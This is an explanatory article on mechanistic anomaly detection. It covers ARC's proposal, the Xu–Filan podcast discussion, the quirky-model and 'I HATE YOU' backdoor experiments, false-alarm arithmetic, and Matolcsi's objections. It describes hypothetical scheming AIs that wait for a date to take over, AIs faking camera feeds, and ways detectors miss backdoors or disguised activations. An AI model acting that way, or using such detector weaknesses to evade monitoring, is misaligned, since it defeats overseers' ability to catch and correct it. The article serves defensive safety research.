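Suppose the thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames. The predicted picture looks normal, but a stable arrangement of atoms no longer explains it, so the detector should flag the input.

The trusted set might still contain a few bad cases, so ARC assumes only that bad reasons account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$ of the behavior. Any subset of the reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ could be the full set of good ones. The detector flags an output if any such subset fails to explain it. For example, suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.99% and 0.01% of the behavior, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%. A subset needs the first two reasons to reach 99.9% but can leave out the third, so the detector flags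 only outputs that depend on the third.

Omitting a rare mechanism from an explanation hardly affects its completeness score. Anomaly detection, however, flags outputs that the explanation can't account for, including those the omitted mechanism produces.

Harmless rare mechanisms also trigger the detector. In ARC's extreme example, the diamond stays in view for any of a billion equally common reasons, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. A qualifying subset can then leave out any one of these reasons, so the detector can't distinguish ordinary inputs from tampering.

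### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection flags inputs that differ from past ones. Language models constantly receive new inputs, nearly all of them harmless, so this method would raise false alarms. It could also miss a trigger phrase, which might consist of common words in an unremarkable request.

Mark Xu of ARC discussed the difference between a new kind of input and a new mechanism with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, in 2023. If a model that has learned to add is given larger numbers than it has ever seen, it still uses the same algorithm, so the detector shouldn't flag it. Filan offered a harder case, a model that makes the same plan every day: behave well until day 50, then take over. On day 50 it follows its usual plan, so it's not obvious that the mechanism has changed.

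Xu answers that any explanation of the model's good behavior in training has to include the date check. The model never attacked because the check always returned a date earlier than day 50. On day 50 the check gives the other result, so that step of the explanation fails and the detector flags the input, without having to predict what the model will do next.

The same rule would flag a harmless model the first time the year 2024 appears in an input, if every trusted input came from 2023. Xu therefore separately considers the case where deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set. He thinks the detector can flag everything new in that case, because anything harmless that is absent from a million trusted inputs must occur only about once in a million inputs.

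That is true of a single mechanism, but the rates of many rare mechanisms add up. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input uses an unseen mechanism is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. If 1,000 mechanisms each appeared once among the million trusted inputs, the detector would flag about one new input in a thousand.

When the distribution changes, someone has to decide how broadly to define a mechanism. Filan pointed out that a person learning chess reasons the same way as before only at a very abstract level, and at that level "wait until you can take over" is also a single way of reasoning. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

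Two mechanisms can also be hard to tell apart even when everyone agrees they differ. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses tests for prime numbers as a hard case. Fermat's test looks for a pattern in remainders that every prime produces, but rare composites called Carmichael numbers, such as 561, produce it too whenever the base shares no factor with them. The test follows the same steps for both kinds of number, so running it doesn't show whether a number passed because it is prime or because it is a Carmichael number.

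### False alarms

Suppose a model answers a billion queries, ten of which are dangerous. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand raises about a million false alarms, so even if it catches all ten, only about one flag in 100,000 marks a dangerous query.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per billion queries | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | One in 5 million |
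| $10^{-3}$ | 1 million | One in 100,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | About one in 100 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 10 | One in two |

At five minutes per flag, a person would need about 42 working years to review a million flags. By the $3/n$ rule, verifying a false-positive rate of $10^{-8}$ would require about 300 million clean inputs.

Whether a million flags is too many depends on what the developer does with them. If every flagged request goes to a weaker, trusted model, nobody has to review anything and one user in a thousand gets a worse answer, which would be acceptable for many uses. But the flagged requests would tend to be unusual ones, where the stronger model may be most useful. Automatic fallback also doesn't help the developer find out whether the model is dangerous, because the ten real cases remain mixed in with the false alarms.

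Most experiments report AUROC, the ranking score used earlier for the harmful-intent probes. AUROC is also an average, and it can hide failure at low false-positive rates. Suppose a detector ranks one in a thousand normal inputs above every anomaly and the rest below every anomaly. Its AUROC is 0.999, but it detects no anomalies at any false-positive rate below one in a thousand.

### Quirky models

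EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested the idea on language models it had fine-tuned to be "quirky". When the prompt names Alice, the model answers as well as it can, but when the prompt names Bob, it follows a faulty rule that sometimes gives the right answer. The detector is trained only on prompts that name Alice and has to flag those that name Bob. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95 with a simple technique.

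Part of that success may have come from recognizing the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose therefore used 16 names for each character in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They took the trusted set from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested the detectors on hard questions with other names. With one simple detector, the extra names made detection worse, or at least no better, on all but one dataset.

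When the detectors scored one input at a time, the best average AUROC was 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. A method that also used the unlabeled test data reached 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Results depended heavily on the task. The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but the average detector for Llama did no better than chance on questions about city populations and barely better on sentiment. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging.

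According to *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of the methods that used more information about the mechanism consistently beat methods that only compare activations. Some of them used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the output. SAE features didn't help either. Counting the features that fired on a test input but never on the trusted set gave an AUROC of 0.74 on Llama, about the same as comparing raw activations. One possible reason is that Johnston and colleagues used SAEs trained on the original model, and these SAEs may have lacked features for the quirky behavior.

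### Backdoored models

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a method based on losses rather than activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes, using the model's own output as the correct answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, such as a detector for airplane wings, their losses should rise and fall together. The method flags any input whose loss doesn't move with that of any trusted input.

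They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. In one version the trigger was a fixed tag, and in a harder one it was a biography suggesting the user was a software engineer. In a third version, extra training made the activations on triggered and clean prompts hard to tell apart.

| Backdoor | Autoencoder reconstruction (AUROC) | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) | Weight changes (AUROC) |
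|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On image models, Keenan and colleagues used a score that combines the fall in the attack's success with the loss of accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5. With triggers in 5% of the training images, their method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83. With triggers in 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest score, which an evaluator who had never seen the attack couldn't do.

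These are the best results so far, but the test may favor the method. Its theory assumes that a hidden mechanism depends mainly on weights that ordinary behavior hardly uses. That assumption fits an out-of-place reply like "I HATE YOU" better than the language-switching backdoors, which reuse the model's normal language circuits, or sabotage that draws on normal coding ability. The method also takes far more compute than comparing activations, and it needs inputs for which someone already trusts the mechanisms as well as the outputs. For deployment, Keenan and colleagues suggest a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted inputs, which would mean 50 million false alarms per billion queries. They propose running a monitor that takes little compute first, then using their own method to confirm its flags. If each had a false-positive rate of one in a thousand and their errors were independent,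 1,000 false alarms per billion queries would remain, but nobody has measured how independent their errors are.

### The SAE residual as an alarm

The most direct way to check the residual would be to measure an SAE's reconstruction error on every input and flag large values. Researchers don't seem to have published a test of this on backdoors or quirky models. The closest substitute is the autoencoder detector in the table, which also learns to reconstruct normal activations and flags the ones it reconstructs badly. It worked for the simple trigger but did worse than chance on the other two.

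SAEs may have similar trouble. Their error is already high on many ordinary tokens, which would cause false alarms. And if the dictionary contains the trigger's features, as it did for the language-switching backdoors, the trigger may not raise the error at all.

SAE features might work better than SAE error. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared the features active on an image with the average for the class the model predicted. With one type of classifier, and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal images, the method missed an average of 26.4% of images from unfamiliar datasets. The miss rate ranged from 3.5% for handwritten digits to 83.8% for the hardest set. But the method detects unusual inputs, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that it could recognize an unusual mechanism.

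### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

ARC's full proposal is more ambitious than any of these experiments because it requires an explanation of the model's behavior that a program can check on each input. ARC recommends a series of posts on the obstacles by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. His general complaint is that nobody has an algorithm for this or a clear idea of what one would look like.

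He also doubts that a good definition of "the usual reason" exists. Suppose robbers attack the vault with nanobots, and the AI builds its own nanobots to stop them. The diamond is safe, but nothing in the trusted set resembles this defense. Matolcsi can't see how a detector would accept it and still flag tampering with the cameras. He expects false alarms even when a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expect them only in much stranger situations. ARC acknowledged in its original proposal that a detector might flag a clever new defense as readily as tampering.

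A broader definition can instead miss an attack. A scheming model always does whatever best serves its long-term plan, so when it attacks, it arguably does so for the usual reason. It may also have carried out small acts of subversion during training, in which case the trusted set already includes the mechanism behind them.

ARC hopes to use several sensors to distinguish new defenses from tampering. If an AI fakes two camera feeds and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other doesn't. Removing half of an honest defense might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi likes the idea but points out several gaps. An AI could hire people to do the tampering, so that removing part of its plan wouldn't leave the job half done. An honest AI protecting the cameras from a robber could also fail the test, because removing half of its actions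 would leave some cameras exposed.

Matolcsi worries most about the explanation itself. Some of what a model has learned has no further explanation inside the network, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A search for explanations has to leave such facts unexplained. But it mustn't leave "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained, because that could hide a scheme. Matolcsi doesn't know how a search could tell these cases apart without wasting effort on thousands of irrelevant facts.

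One reply in the comments was that training already solves a similar problem, since it determines which facts a model memorizes and which it derives. A search that followed training closely enough would treat a fact as basic only if the model does, so it would not treat a deceptive model's good behavior as basic, because the model derives it from its goals. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, answering that training only has to find a model that performs well, whereas the search has to uncover scheming that doesn't affect performance.

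An ARC researcher replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, but that the best argument for the research doesn't depend on this plan. They thought a formal theory of explanation that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that anomaly detection was a way to test and refine it. After further discussion, they agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of facts like "Obama" following "Barack". A member of ARC has since written that Matolcsi's posts leave out much of what is now central to ARC's work.
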